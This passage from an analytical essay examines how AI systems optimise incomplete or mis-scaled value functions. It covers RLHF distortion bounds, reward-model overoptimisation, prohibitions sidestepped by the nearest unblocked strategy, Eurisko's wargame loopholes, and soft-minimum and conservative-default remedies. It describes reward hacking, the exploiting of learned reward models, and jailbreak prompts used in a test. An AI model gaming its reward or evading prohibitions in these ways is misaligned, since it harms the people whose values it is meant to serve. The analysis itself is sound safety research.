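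The direction of the error varies. If utilities are roughly normally distributed, a Borda count gives very high and very low utilities less influence than an average would. This harms the students who need the grant, but it would also stop a few people with extreme preferences from dominating. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the theory on artificial options numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an option's utility equals its number. From 0.8 upwards, a hidden variable makes its utility either twice its number or zero, with equal probability. Option 1 has the highest average utility, but its Borda count is only 0.55, against about 0.9 for an option just below 0.8. The learned function closely followed the Borda count, so in this case the error happens to favour caution.

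Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much such errors can reduce average utility when the comparisons come from many people. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, for whichever population makes this ratio largest. Each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a parameter β describes how reliably users choose what is better for them. At β = 5, a user whose utility is 1 for one answer and 0 for the other chooses the better answer 99.3% of the time.

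If each user makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least (β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β). At β = 5 this is about 2.5, so every method achieves at most 39% of the available average utility on some population, however many users take part. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a single reward model to everyone's comparisons, which is in effect the utility function of a "mythical" average user. It then trains the chatbot to score well on that model. For large β, RLHF's distortion is at least about twice the unavoidable minimum.

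Developers normally also require the trained chatbot to stay close to the original one. Under this limit, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with β, even when the standard of comparison is the best chatbot that respects the same limit. If the pairs for comparison are drawn in a correlated way, the distortion has no upper bound. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback looks for a chatbot whose answers no permitted rival beats in an average comparison. Its distortion is about β/2 with or without the limit.

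These are worst cases for the average over a population, which isn't what U_H is for. For a single person with one set of utilities, enough repeated comparisons would bring the distortion down to its ideal value of 1. The results would be relevant to one person if her answers came from several moods with different utilities and the designer wanted the average over them, because that is mathematically the same kind of mixture.

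### Values that nobody asked about

An interviewer may also miss one of the person's values. Suppose knowledge never comes up, so the optimiser maximises a function of comfort and friendship only. If the person's values follow the weighted sum, the omission does no harm, because the optimiser would have allocated nothing to knowledge anyway. If r is really 0.5, the optimiser chooses 170 units of comfort and 130 of friendship, and the person loses 18% of the available value. If r is really 0, the optimiser chooses 160 and 140, and the result has no value to the person.

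Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general result about omissions of this kind. Their model concerns one person, whom they call the principal, and a robot that acts for them. It makes the following assumptions:

- The person's utility depends on L attributes of the world. It is continuous, and it strictly increases with each attribute.
- Resources are limited. A state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a continuous function that strictly increases with every attribute. Each attribute also has a floor below which it can't fall.
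- The robot's proxy is continuous and strictly increases with each attribute it mentions, but it mentions fewer than L of them.
- The robot keeps improving the proxy until it reaches, or comes as close as it likes to, the highest score that any possible state allows.

A first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could lower one a little, use the freed resources to raise a mentioned attribute, and so increase the proxy's value. This may be harmless, as it was for the person with the weighted sum.

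The main theorem gives the condition under which optimising an incomplete proxy is harmful. For every level of utility, the set of possible states that reach at least that level must be compact, which here means roughly that the set doesn't stretch out to infinity. In other words, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. If this condition holds, then for any level of utility, however low, and any attribute the proxy leaves out, utility will end up at or below that level, provided the attribute's lower limit is low enough. The losses therefore have no limit, whichever optimisation algorithm the robot uses. Conversely, if the condition fails, there is some incomplete proxy that a robot could fully optimise while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

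Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of resource spent on it. They find that the condition holds if each sensitivity never rises as its attribute grows and eventually falls towards zero, if utility and resource use are both sums of separate terms for the attributes, and if the amount of resource needed to raise an attribute never becomes negligible. Diminishing returns are very common in human life, so this covers many realistic cases. The person's diminishing returns make the omission harmful, because the robot keeps spending resources on things that have stopped mattering to them.

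They give the example of a system that recommends content online. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. If none can fall below zero, the highest possible total is 20, with each at 5. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, a total of 14.1. In their simulation, which begins with high diversity and well-being, the total rises for a while and then falls below its starting value. This eventual loss occurs whichever two attributes the system maximises.

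This example also shows that the theorem's unlimited losses depend heavily on how far a value can fall. Diversity of content can't fall far below zero, so its loss is bounded, but suffering can become very great. For U_H, the theorem is most worrying for values that people seldom mention because nothing in ordinary life threatens them. Armstrong's procedure is supposed to cover them by asking about hypothetical situations, but someone has to think of the questions. Even values that people do mention get little protection under a plain weighted sum with a fixed budget, because every value falls to its minimum except the one that adds most to the sum per unit of budget.

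Remedies also follow from the model. If the robot keeps every unmentioned attribute at its current level, any gain in the proxy is a real gain, but the robot then needs to know which attributes nobody mentioned. The person could instead revise the proxy as the world changes. If the robot might wreck an unmentioned attribute for a negligible gain, the best guarantee is to switch the robot off immediately. If the robot never wastes resources, the person can list the attributes that currently have the highest sensitivity, let the robot make a limited improvement, and then draw up a new list. This works only if the robot changes the world slowly compared with how fast the person reacts and doesn't interfere with the revisions.

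### When one value takes the resources

Values that were mentioned can also lose out if another value is easier to raise. Suppose a designer measures knowledge in half-units by mistake, so that every real unit counts twice. Under the weighted sum, knowledge now adds 0.50 per unit of budget, more than comfort's 0.40, and it receives all 300 units although the person cares about it least. At r = 0.5 it receives 92 units instead of 54. The same happens without any mistake if a unit of budget produces twice as much knowledge as it does of any other good.

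The effect depends on how the rule treats shortages. In the limit r = 0, doubling the count for knowledge multiplies the value of every division by the same factor, so the best division doesn't change. At r = −1 the mistake works in the opposite direction, and knowledge gets 67 units instead of 87 because the function treats it as already plentiful. Generous scaling therefore attracts resources, as is usually expected, only under rules where a surplus of one good makes up fairly well for a shortage of another, as in the weighted sum that Armstrong proposes. Rescaling Nadia's friendships had a similar effect on her choice of job, but a powerful optimiser can act on a scaling error far more thoroughly than someone choosing among three jobs.

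Some things are easy to raise because they are means to something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that can stay at an intermediate goal or move on to the final one. The final goal gives a large reward M, but pursuing it means spending a very long time in an ordinary state. The proxy also gives a reward of M/20 at the intermediate goal, which has no value in itself. An agent that stays there gets M/20 at every step, which is more on average than it would get by pursuing the final goal, so the best policy under the proxy never moves on. Armstrong notes that people don't distinguish well between means and ends. If Nadia says she prefers a large salary, a procedure may record salary as an end in itself, although she mostly wants money for what it buys.

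Earlier research had shown that a language model trained on a single reward model improves at first and then gets worse. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) reported what they believed was the first experiment to study this problem with combined rewards. They trained GPT-2, already an old and small model, to write the next line of a conversation from the DailyDialog dataset. The reward was a weighted sum of two scores. METEOR measures how closely the wording matches the real next line, and an intent score measures whether the line serves the same purpose, such as asking a question. They judged true quality by an average of other automatic measures of the text's quality and diversity.

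They first trained the model on each score separately, with five random seeds. True quality rose and then fell both times, and they call the score at which it peaked a "proxy point". They then fitted a surface to true quality as a function of both scores. The surface's highest point differed from the pair of separate proxy points, which they attribute to correlation between the two scores. They did not vary the correlation, so the experiment is better evidence that the scores interact than that correlation is the cause.

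Moskovitz and colleagues used the proxy points to replace fixed weights. Their most successful algorithm adjusts the weight of each score during training so that both scores settle at their proxy points, and otherwise keeps the model as close as possible to its original behaviour. This gave higher true quality than training on the best fixed weights they found with a similar number of trial runs. It was also more stable when training lasted three times as long, whereas the best fixed weights depend on when training stops. Targets 10% higher or lower gave worse results, as did proxy points found for each score separately.

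Both scores and the standard of quality in the experiment are automatic measures, so it does not test one person's values or disagreement between people. It does show that each part of a combined reward can stop being useful at a different point, and that finding these points for each part separately does not reveal the best combination. The remedy needed access to the true standard to find the points, and the search was small because there were only two scores. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later tried the same kind of constraint with a single learned reward model, so it did not extend the test to more parts. More recent systems still have the underlying weakness. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a reward model that learned only from an expert model's numerical scores failed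 within 200 steps of training. Updating it restored its accuracy, but further training soon exploited the new version too.

### Concepts that come apart

The values discussed so far have had clear meanings, but many of the words people use for their values, such as "natural", stand for several things that usually occur together. In ordinary life, it hardly matters which of these a person cares about, because the same products score well on all of them. But an optimiser may find something that scores extremely well on one and terribly on another, and then the difference matters a great deal. This is an example of the extremal Goodhart effect.

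A strong correlation in ordinary data gives little protection. Suppose that naturalness and healthiness, both measured in standard deviations from the average, have a correlation of 0.9 among the products in the shops, and that one product in a million scores 10 for naturalness and −10 for healthiness. That product lowers the correlation only to about 0.8998, so nobody would notice it in the data, but a search for the most natural product might well select it. A product that doesn't exist yet has no effect on the data, and its healthiness could be as low as you like. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) similarly points out that when a proxy correlates with the true reward under an existing policy, the true reward can still be arbitrarily negative in situations that policy never visits.

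Armstrong's remedy of replacing such a word with its connotations is sensible, but someone still has to decide which connotations the person's preference depends on. In his example, a person opposes artificial genetic modification. Selective breeding that achieved the same result would be acceptable if the person objects to the technique, but not if they are wary of this kind of optimisation in general. This distinction matters very little when selective breeding is slow, but a great deal when an AI can do it very quickly.

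The substitution can also bring back the problems of the weighted sum. If a procedure replaces "natural" with separate terms for healthy, traditional and non-polluting, and then adds them, an optimiser can concentrate on whichever is easiest to raise. If it keeps "natural" and "healthy" as separate preferences when the person had only one concern, that concern counts twice. Armstrong's grouping of similar preferences reduces the double counting, but if the groups are based on which concepts occur together in ordinary life, they may merge preferences that the person would want to keep apart once those concepts no longer occurred together.

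### Prohibitions that are outbid or sidestepped

A designer who foresees one of these failures may add a term to the function that penalises it, but a large enough gain elsewhere in the sum will outweigh the penalty. Suppose that the person with three goods also strongly objects to breaking promises, and that the designer gives each broken promise a penalty of 10. In ordinary life, breaking a promise might free 2 units of resources, worth 0.8 as comfort, so the penalty prevents it. A system with much larger opportunities might free 100 units, worth 40, so it would break the promise. A penalty of 1,000 would only raise the threshold to 2,500 units. An infinite penalty can't be outweighed, but nearly every action carries some small chance of breaking a promise, so the system would do little except minimise that chance.

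Armstrong's safeguard, the strong preference against killing everyone, has the same weakness unless the other terms have limits. Nadia's three weights add up to 14, so if each of her functions stays between 0 and 1, no combination of them can outweigh a prohibition with a weight above 14. If her salary can score 10, as in the straight-line extension, salary alone contributes 60.

Siththaranjan and colleagues observed something similar in a reward function for chatbots. They used a dataset in which people had compared pairs of answers, choosing the more helpful and honest answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. They fitted one function to each half and one to the whole dataset. They then tested the functions on jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each prompt came with a safe answer and a harmful one.

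| Comparisons used | Harmful answer scores higher | Agreement with people about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Harmful answers are often the more "helpful" ones, since a safe answer usually refuses the request. In a quarter of the cases, the combined function gave this helpfulness more weight than the harm. The function trained on harmlessness alone rarely made this mistake, but it was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. Nobody trained a chatbot on these functions in the experiment, so the figures show only which answers such training would favour.

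Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested a variant that estimates a range of scores for each answer, to reflect the conflicting standards behind the comparisons. In one version, which divides the scores into fixed levels, harmful answers had the higher average score 32.1% of the time. When the researchers ranked answers by a very pessimistic score from the range instead, the figure fell to 13.4%, and agreement about helpfulness stayed at 66.2%. Ranking this way helps because an answer that is good by one standard and bad by the other has a wide range, and so a low pessimistic score.

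A designer can also make the prohibition a constraint instead of a term in the sum, so that success elsewhere can't compensate for breaking it. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) analyses an approach in which training maximises one main objective while each of the other dimensions of preference must reach a minimum score. A high score on the main objective then can't make up for a shortfall on another dimension, at least if training finds the exact solution. But the scores come from reward models learned from human comparisons, so a chatbot can satisfy a constraint by exploiting errors in the reward model that scores it.

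Even a precisely worded constraint may exclude too little. If an AI selected a harmful action because it scored very well, a slightly different action that the constraint doesn't cover will often score almost as well and do almost as much harm. Alignment researchers call this the nearest unblocked strategy problem. For example, if an AI designed to make people happy plans to give them heroin, and its designers forbid heroin, its next best plan is likely to involve another drug with the same effect.

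A real example comes from Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, which he used to design fleets for a naval wargame. The rules required each fleet to keep a certain share of its tonnage out of the battle as fuel tenders. Eurisko's designs used warships as tenders, so that damaged ships at the front could change places with fresh ones from the rear. The rules explicitly allowed this, but players had hardly ever done it. The organisers changed the rules for 1982 so that ships could no longer change places instantly. By Lenat's account, the changes introduced more loopholes than they removed. One was for a damaged ship to sink itself so that it didn't slow down the fleet.

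The problem arises when three conditions hold. First, the AI searches for whatever scores well, so if one solution is blocked, it finds another of the same kind. Second, the range of possible actions is too rich for anyone to list everything close to a forbidden one. Chemistry, for example, offers many substances that are almost heroin, whereas in noughts and crosses no other square is almost the centre. Third, the AI lacks a complete definition of what people value. A chess program doesn't need a growing list of forbidden moves, because it has an exact definition of winning.

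The third condition makes the problem awkward for U_H, which is meant to define what a person values. If the synthesis were complete, a simple instruction to avoid low-value outcomes would cover all the loopholes. Having to add prohibitions because the synthesis gives bad results is evidence that the synthesis is incomplete, and the prohibitions will probably have gaps in the same places.

Many people think a capable AI would do better than the examples suggest. Suppose a cleaning robot knocks over a white vase, its programmers forbid it to break white vases, and it then breaks a blue one. A child scolded for breaking a white vase would understand that other vases mattered too. An AI could perhaps learn the same way, by treating each prohibition as an example of a more general rule. This is more plausible than it once was, because modern neural networks often generalise well to cases they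 haven't seen.

Generalising from prohibitions works well when the intended rule is simpler than the alternatives. "Don't break vases" is simpler than a rule that lists vase colours, so a preference for simple rules leads to the right one. But an unwanted rule is sometimes simpler. If people show approval by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" may fit every correction they have made, and it is much simpler than an account of what they value.

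## Diminishing returns and minimum rules as protection

Prohibitions don't change the trade-offs between a person's values. A designer could instead change the rule that combines the values, so that a surplus of one can't make up for the loss of another. The case for this depends on the claim that human value is fragile, meaning that the loss of one component can ruin an otherwise excellent outcome.

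### The claim that value is fragile

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for this in *Value is Fragile* (2009). One of his examples is boredom, the wish not to do the same thing repeatedly. A mind with every human value except this one might find the single best experience and replay it forever. Another mind might want all the feelings people enjoy without caring whether they correspond to anything, so it would feel that it had helped a friend without helping anyone. *Complexity of value* compares leaving out one value to dialling nine digits of a ten-digit phone number correctly, which doesn't connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend.

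Yudkowsky thinks that several different losses would each destroy all the value of the future, but he says that not every loss would. *In Praise of Boredom* lists sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three qualities whose loss would matter most, and says that losing any one would destroy *most* of the expected value. A rule that treats every component as essential therefore goes further than his claim. The evidence is also limited, since it consists of people's reactions to imagined futures. Armstrong's procedure gives less weight to judgements about such extreme situations, so the synthesised utility function might not reflect how fragile a person's values are.

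### From diminishing returns to a minimum

The mildest way to write fragility into a utility function is to make each further unit of a good worth less than the one before. In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Armstrong (2019) gives the example of a robot that earns reward at only one end of a row of squares and thinks the left end is slightly more likely. If every turn on the correct square is worth 1, the robot does best to go left and stay there forever. If instead the next turn after n turns on the correct square is worth only 1/(ln n + 1), the robot does best to keep returning to both ends, as long as it discounts future rewards and gives both squares some chance of being correct.

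This guarantee can have almost no practical effect. If the robot gives the right square a 1% chance, another turn on the left is the better bet until 0.99/(ln n + 1) falls below 0.01, which takes about 10⁴² turns. Returns have to diminish fast enough for the guarantee to matter, but a commenter on Armstrong's post pointed out that their exact shape may be hard to infer. The commenter added that if the robot averages over several possible shapes, the slowest-falling ones will probably dominate. Armstrong replied that rescaling them would prevent this.

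The strictest rule is a minimum, under which an outcome is only as good as its worst component. A soft minimum comes close to this but still allows small trade-offs. For components x₁ to xₙ, with weights that add up to 1, one version is

M = −(1/k) × ln(w₁e^(−kx₁) + w₂e^(−kx₂) + … + wₙe^(−kxₙ)).

The number k sets the sharpness. When k is close to 0, M is close to the weighted average, and as k grows, M approaches the lowest component. Suppose that two components with equal weights stand at 2 and 6:

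| Sharpness k | Soft minimum | Value of a small gain in the lower component, relative to the same gain in the higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.80 | 1.5 times |
| 1 | 2.68 | 55 times |
| 10 | 2.07 | about 2 × 10¹⁷ times |

At k = 10, the rule is soft in name only.

This version always rises when any component rises, but another common version does not. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback* (Williams, 2024) uses an average in which each component x has a weight proportional to e^(−x/T), so low components count most. With T = 1, components of 0 and 1 score 0.27, while components of 0 and 2 score only 0.24. Raising the higher component lowers the score because that component loses weight faster than it gains value. A powerful optimiser using this formula could therefore raise its score by making part of someone's life worse.

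Hard and soft minimums also require more of normalisation than a sum does. Adding 5 to every score on Nadia's friendship scale changes no choice based on a weighted sum, but under a minimum it makes friendship look plentiful, so the optimiser improves something else instead. The designer must therefore decide which levels of friendship and pay are equally bad, as well as how much a step on each scale is worth.

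### A thousand candidate values

In *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* (2018), Armstrong tested a minimum rule in a model. He wanted to show that an ordinary expected-utility maximiser can avoid Goodhart effects if its utility function reflects everything the designers know, including how uncertain they are.

The model has 1,005 variables, which all start at 0 and can only rise. The agent knows that people care about 5 of them. People also care about 100 of the other 1,000, but the agent doesn't know which. It has a budget of 1,000 to spend on the variables. Spending 200 on one raises it to about 14, which implies that the level is the square root of the spending. Between 1 and 99 of the unknown variables are "stiff", meaning they take 40 times as much spending to reach any given level.

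Armstrong compares three objectives: the mean of the 5 known variables, the expected mean of all 105 that matter, and the expected minimum of those 105. The table shows our calculation for 40 stiff variables with square-root returns. We add a fourth objective, the expected mean of the variables' logarithms, as an example of strongly diminishing returns.

| Objective | Each known variable | Each ordinary unknown | Each stiff unknown | Expected mean of the 105 | Expected minimum of the 105 |
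|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the known 5 | 14.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Expected mean | 8.3 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 1.15 | 0.03 |
| Expected mean logarithm | 3.1 | 0.98 | 0.15 | 1.05 | 0.17 |
| Expected minimum | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

Under the first objective, the agent spends everything on the known variables, which is a Goodhart effect. Under the second, the agent raises each variable in proportion to its chance of mattering divided by its cost. An ordinary unknown variable with a 10% chance of mattering reaches a tenth of the level of a known one, and a stiff one reaches a four-hundredth. This does well on average, but the chance that none of the 40 stiff variables matters is only about 1.4%, so the agent almost certainly neglects something that people care about.

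Under the minimum rule, the agent raises all 1,005 variables to the same level. If s of them are stiff, that level is √(1000 / (1005 + 39s)), which is about 1.0 for s = 0, 0.62 for s = 40 and 0.45 for s = 99. Armstrong thought this behaviour was much closer to what people would want, and said it did not feel "Goodharty at all".

However, the minimum rule devotes 62% of the budget to stiff variables when there are 40 of them, although on average only four matter. Its expected mean is even slightly lower than that from ignoring the 100 unknown values. It is the better choice only if a future is about as good as its worst component. The logarithmic objective is an attractive compromise, since it gives up 9% of the best possible mean and makes the expected minimum about five times as high as under the second objective.

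Our figures differ from the post's in two respects. The post gives an expected mean for the second objective of about 0.13, falling to 0.12 as the number of stiff variables rises, whereas ours falls from 1.17 to 1.13. The post probably uses a different scale, since dividing the total by 1,005 instead of 105 would give about 0.12 throughout. The post also describes an agent that follows the minimum rule but puts little effort into stiff variables until there are about 40 of them. If a given level costs 40 times as much for a stiff variable, keeping all variables at the same level is best even when only one is stiff. The post's pattern appears if the same spending raises a stiff variable only a fortieth as far, which makes a given level cost 1,600 times as much. The agent then switches to equal levels at 39 stiff variables, and with 40 the common level is 0.12. The minimum rule would then be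 far more expensive than the table suggests.

### What the model leaves out

The agent starts with a complete list of candidate variables, and Armstrong asks what would happen if the list were incomplete. If even one variable that matters is missing, it stays at 0, and so does the true minimum, however well the agent balances the rest. A single omission therefore makes the minimum rule fail completely by its own standard, but lowers the mean by only about one part in 105. Armstrong suggests looking back at human minds to find further variables, but says this may be difficult.

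He also notes that every variable in the model is better when it is higher. Suppose we add a variable that certainly matters, but the agent doesn't know whether people want it high or low. While this variable stays at 0, the minimum can't rise above 0. If both directions are equally likely, changing it doesn't improve the expected minimum, so the agent has no reason to raise the other variables. If there is a 60% chance that higher is better, the agent raises this variable along with the others to about 1, for an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. This is not very conservative, since the agent accepts a 40% chance of making things worse than if it had done nothing.

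Data on people's choices may not settle whether a principle should count for or against an answer. Williams trained separate models to score answers on principles such as factuality and the avoidance of sycophancy, then fitted a weighted sum of the scores to people's choices. Avoiding sycophancy got a negative weight because people had tended to choose the more sycophantic answers. It's far from clear that they would want flattery if they thought about it.

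One commenter on the model observed that real-world variables interact; for example, producing more energy may mean strip-mining a forest. Armstrong answered that a shared budget already captures some of this, and that more complicated trade-offs could be modelled similarly. Another commenter said that the approach doesn't cover actions with perverse effects on known variables, or changes in how those variables relate to what people want. Armstrong replied that an agent will act more conservatively if it expects such a change and its utility function includes it. That is true, but it helps only with changes that somebody has anticipated.

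When asked about people who would divert the agent's spending to their own ends, Armstrong conceded that the model doesn't really deal with adversaries. An adversary can, however, make a minimum the right rule. A commenter on Armstrong's *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021) imagines driving across ground where an opponent has laid mines. A driver who can't predict where the mines are has to plan for the worst arrangement rather than treat every position as equally likely, because the opponent chose the positions to do the most damage. The analogy gives limited support for a minimum in the 1,000-variable model, because the variables that people care about are not usually hidden by an enemy.

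Another commenter suspected that the computation would be impossible with a realistic number of variables, and considered this a fatal objection. There are about 6 × 10¹³⁹ ways to choose 100 variables from 1,000. The model avoids this problem because variables of the same type are interchangeable, so the agent has only three levels to set. With less orderly values, an agent could estimate the expected minimum from a random sample of the possibilities. The estimate could miss rare combinations with very bad results, but the objection does not seem fatal.

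### When one component governs everything

Under a hard minimum, the agent works to raise whichever component is lowest, however unimportant it is. If a designer mistakenly adds a worthless variable to the known ones, raising it might take a million times the resources needed to raise an ordinary variable. In that case, with no stiff variables, an agent maximising the minimum puts 99.9% of its resources into the worthless variable, and everything ends up at 0.03 instead of 1.0. Under the logarithmic objective, the same mistake lowers the other variables by only 0.5%.

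A component that is stuck at 0 whatever the agent does is worse still, because every outcome in the model then has a minimum of 0 and the agent is indifferent between them. The soft minimum M handles this case well because the stuck component adds the same amount inside the logarithm for every outcome, so M ranks outcomes that are certain just as it would without that component.

Giving a trivial component a low weight does little to stop it from taking priority over important ones. In M, dividing a component's weight by 100 has the same effect on its urgency as raising its level by 4.6/k. At k = 10, this is less than half a unit, so the trivial component still takes priority once it falls half a unit below the important ones. It would be better to build the triviality into the component's scale. If even its total loss counts as a level of 9 out of 10, it will rarely be the lowest component.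 But the designer then needs to know how bad a total loss would be, which ordinary choices seldom reveal.

In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, Armstrong divides the variables into groups that behave differently:

- Valuable variables add up in the ordinary way.
- Necessary variables, such as the existence of conscious minds, reduce that sum to zero if any of them becomes negative.
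- Potentially disastrous variables, such as suffering on a scale where lower is worse, each subtract e^(−v) at level v. The penalty is 1 at v = 0 and about 22,000 at v = −10.

One variable can belong to two groups. Happiness might add up normally in ordinary conditions but become disastrous when it is very low. The agent doesn't know which candidates belong in each group, so it averages over the possibilities. If one candidate in a thousand is necessary, letting a single candidate become negative lowers the expected sum by about 0.1%, and the agent will accept that for a larger gain elsewhere. Under a hard minimum over whole utility functions, the agent would reject the trade however large the gain.

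This arrangement fits Yudkowsky's claim better than a minimum over everything, because only some losses are ruinous. It also tolerates some mistakes. If the designer misjudges how many of the candidates matter, parts of the function change by a constant factor, which usually does little harm. Putting a variable in the wrong group can still be disastrous, since an agent that treats conscious minds as merely valuable may trade them away.

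### Tests on learning systems

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022) tested related rules on agents in simple grid worlds. An earlier rule, MORE, adds up −e^(−x) for each objective. When outcomes are certain, it ranks them in the same order as M with equal weights and k = 1. Their rule, SFELLA, uses ln(x + 1) for gains and 1 − e^(−x) for losses, so a gain of 3 adds 1.4 and a loss of 3 subtracts 19. In a foraging task with an extra resource that never ran out, SFELLA collected more of that resource while giving up very little of the old one. Overall, they found SFELLA more responsive to rewards than MORE, though still averse to losses. They suggested that preventing any one objective from dominating might reduce Goodhart effects, but left this for later work.

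Williams compared seven rules for combining the scores for a dozen principles, including a weighted sum, a minimum, a soft minimum and a geometric mean. The scoring models learned from comparisons supplied by GPT-3.5-Turbo. When GPT-4-Turbo judged the results for GPT-2-medium, every rule clearly beat training on a single preference model, but the differences between the rules were indistinguishable from noise.

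We would expect this result if the training never reached the amounts at which the rules disagree, as with the small changes in the three-goods example. The judge also chose whichever answer was better overall, so it could have overlooked the loss of one principle. The experiment gives designers little reason to prefer a minimum rule in ordinary training and provides almost no evidence about extreme optimisation.

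### Preferences about the kind of person to be

Armstrong suggests a soft minimum for preferences about a person's own identity. He values both preventing human extinction and reducing poverty, and he wouldn't mind if a weighted sum led him to work on only one of them. He also values being generous and reading interesting books, but he would complain if an optimiser made him give up either one completely.

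Suppose Nadia has ten free hours a week. An hour spent helping people adds 2 to her generosity score, and an hour of reading adds 1 to her reading score. With equal weights, a sum gives all ten hours to helping. A hard minimum gives 3.3 hours to helping and 6.7 to reading, which brings both scores to 6.7. The soft minimum M with k = 0.1 gives 5.6 hours to helping and 4.4 to reading, but with k below about 0.035 it gives no time to reading. The closer the rule is to a hard minimum, the more time goes to reading, which adds less per hour, and Nadia may not want that either.

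The minimum also has to be taken over a long enough period. If Nadia either helps or reads each evening, one of the two scores is always zero, so a nightly minimum would always be zero. With a monthly minimum, the better choice tonight depends on what she has already done that month. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) makes the same point about reinforcement learning, where the usual kind of reward depends only on the current step and cannot express every max-min objective. Armstrong allows U_H to depend on a person's history, so he can define such a preference, but a system trained in the usual way would need a record of past scores in its current state.

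Armstrong thinks the person's own exchange rates should ultimately decide how all these preferences combine. In the meantime, a soft minimum also protects identity preferences that people would rather lose, such as a proud wish never to accept help. Nadia's meta-preferences can reduce the weight of such a wish, but a sharp soft minimum responds very weakly to weights. At k = 10, halving the weight has the same effect as raising the wish's level by 0.07, so the optimiser would keep protecting a trait she wants to lose.

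## Conservative defaults for unfamiliar situations

A minimum rule changes how values trade off, but it still needs a value for every situation, including those where the person's judgements are missing, ambiguous or unreliable. A conservative default is the value or behaviour that a designer assigns in those cases. It should stop a system from entering a strange situation merely because the situation gets a high score from a preference that was badly extended to cover it.

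### Four kinds of default

Armstrong's agenda includes two kinds of conservative default. Judgements about extreme situations get less weight, and ambiguous extreme situations get a small negative value that other considerations can outweigh. A designer could instead give an unfamiliar situation the worst value that any candidate utility function assigns to it. The remaining kind is a default behaviour, such as following a policy known to be safe or asking a human.

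These defaults can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose a system could merge Nadia's mind with her best friend's. The merger scores 20 if her wish for company extends to "never being apart", but −30 if it extends to "having somebody else to talk to". An ordinary life with friends scores 8 on both readings. Nadia says the merger sounds dreadful, and her objection subtracts 15 from its score if given full weight. The system uses the "never being apart" reading except where it looks for the worst one.

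| Default | Score of the merger | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | Ordinary life |
| Her answer counts for a tenth | 18.5 | Merger |
| The same, with a penalty of 5 | 13.5 | Merger |
| The same, with the worst reading | −31.5 | Ordinary life |
| Ask before any merger | Not needed | Ordinary life until she agrees |

Lowering the weight is not a reliable protection on its own. It makes the system less cautious here, because it discounts Nadia's objection but not the extended preference behind the merger. If she favoured the merger, lowering the weight would make the system more cautious.

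### Situations where concepts come apart

Armstrong argued for the negative value in *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations* (2019). One of his examples is a race of beings created to enjoy being slaves. Our usual objections to slavery don't quite apply to them, because we normally expect slaves to be unwilling. If such beings existed, there would be little point in freeing them against their will, but it would be hard to say whether anyone should change what they want. It is much easier to say nobody should create them, since robots without consciousness could do the same work.

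He therefore proposes an automatic penalty for situations in which the ideas behind a strong preference no longer go together. The person may not want to avoid these situations, so the penalty overrides their preferences to some extent. But it applies only "initially". For example, ideas about gender and sexuality that used to go together have been separating for some time, and a person who reflects on the new arrangements may be happy with them.

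Armstrong accepts that this is biased towards the status quo. A commenter asked whether people who had never conceived of liberty should change their world to be like ours, and worried that the rule favours whatever starting point one has. Armstrong replied that he is synthesising the values of a particular person at a particular time, so he gives those values special status. This is consistent with his project, but it gives people with other values no reason to accept the result.

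A penalty of this kind also gives the system a reason to stop people from creating ambiguous situations. A powerful system built in 1900 might have resisted changes in women's roles because those changes made an old concept ambiguous. A rule requiring the system to ask before it acts doesn't create this incentive.

Armstrong later described the breakdown of concepts more formally as "model splintering". A model in his sense has a set of features, a range of situations where it applies, and probabilities that connect the features. Suppose every red object a sorting robot has seen is a cube, and every cube is red. "Count the red objects" and "count the cubes" then give the same reward. If the robot moves to a world with blue cubes, the two rules disagree, so its reward function has splintered. The concept of honour has splintered similarly into reputation, personal integrity, chastity and a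 duty of vengeance, among other things.

Armstrong thinks that a system should become conservative when its reward function splinters, and very conservative when it splinters a lot. The system must measure this splintering against its original training situations. If a robot first applies "count the red objects" to the wider world and learns about shape only later, each step seems natural and it never notices the ambiguity between colour and shape.

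The hard part is deciding which extensions count as natural. The rule "count every red object except this one" also fits the training data if the excluded object was not in that data. If the system treated such rules as natural extensions, every new object would splinter every reward function and the warning would be useless. Armstrong's definition requires extensions to be "simple" and roughly equal, but he does not specify how simple or how equal.

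### Fixed and growing penalties

Like the penalties for broken promises, a fixed penalty fails against a function that keeps growing. Suppose an ambiguous situation carries a penalty of 5, and the system can produce something there that adds 0.01 to the score per unit. Producing 500 units cancels the penalty, and producing 10,000 gives the situation a net score of 95.

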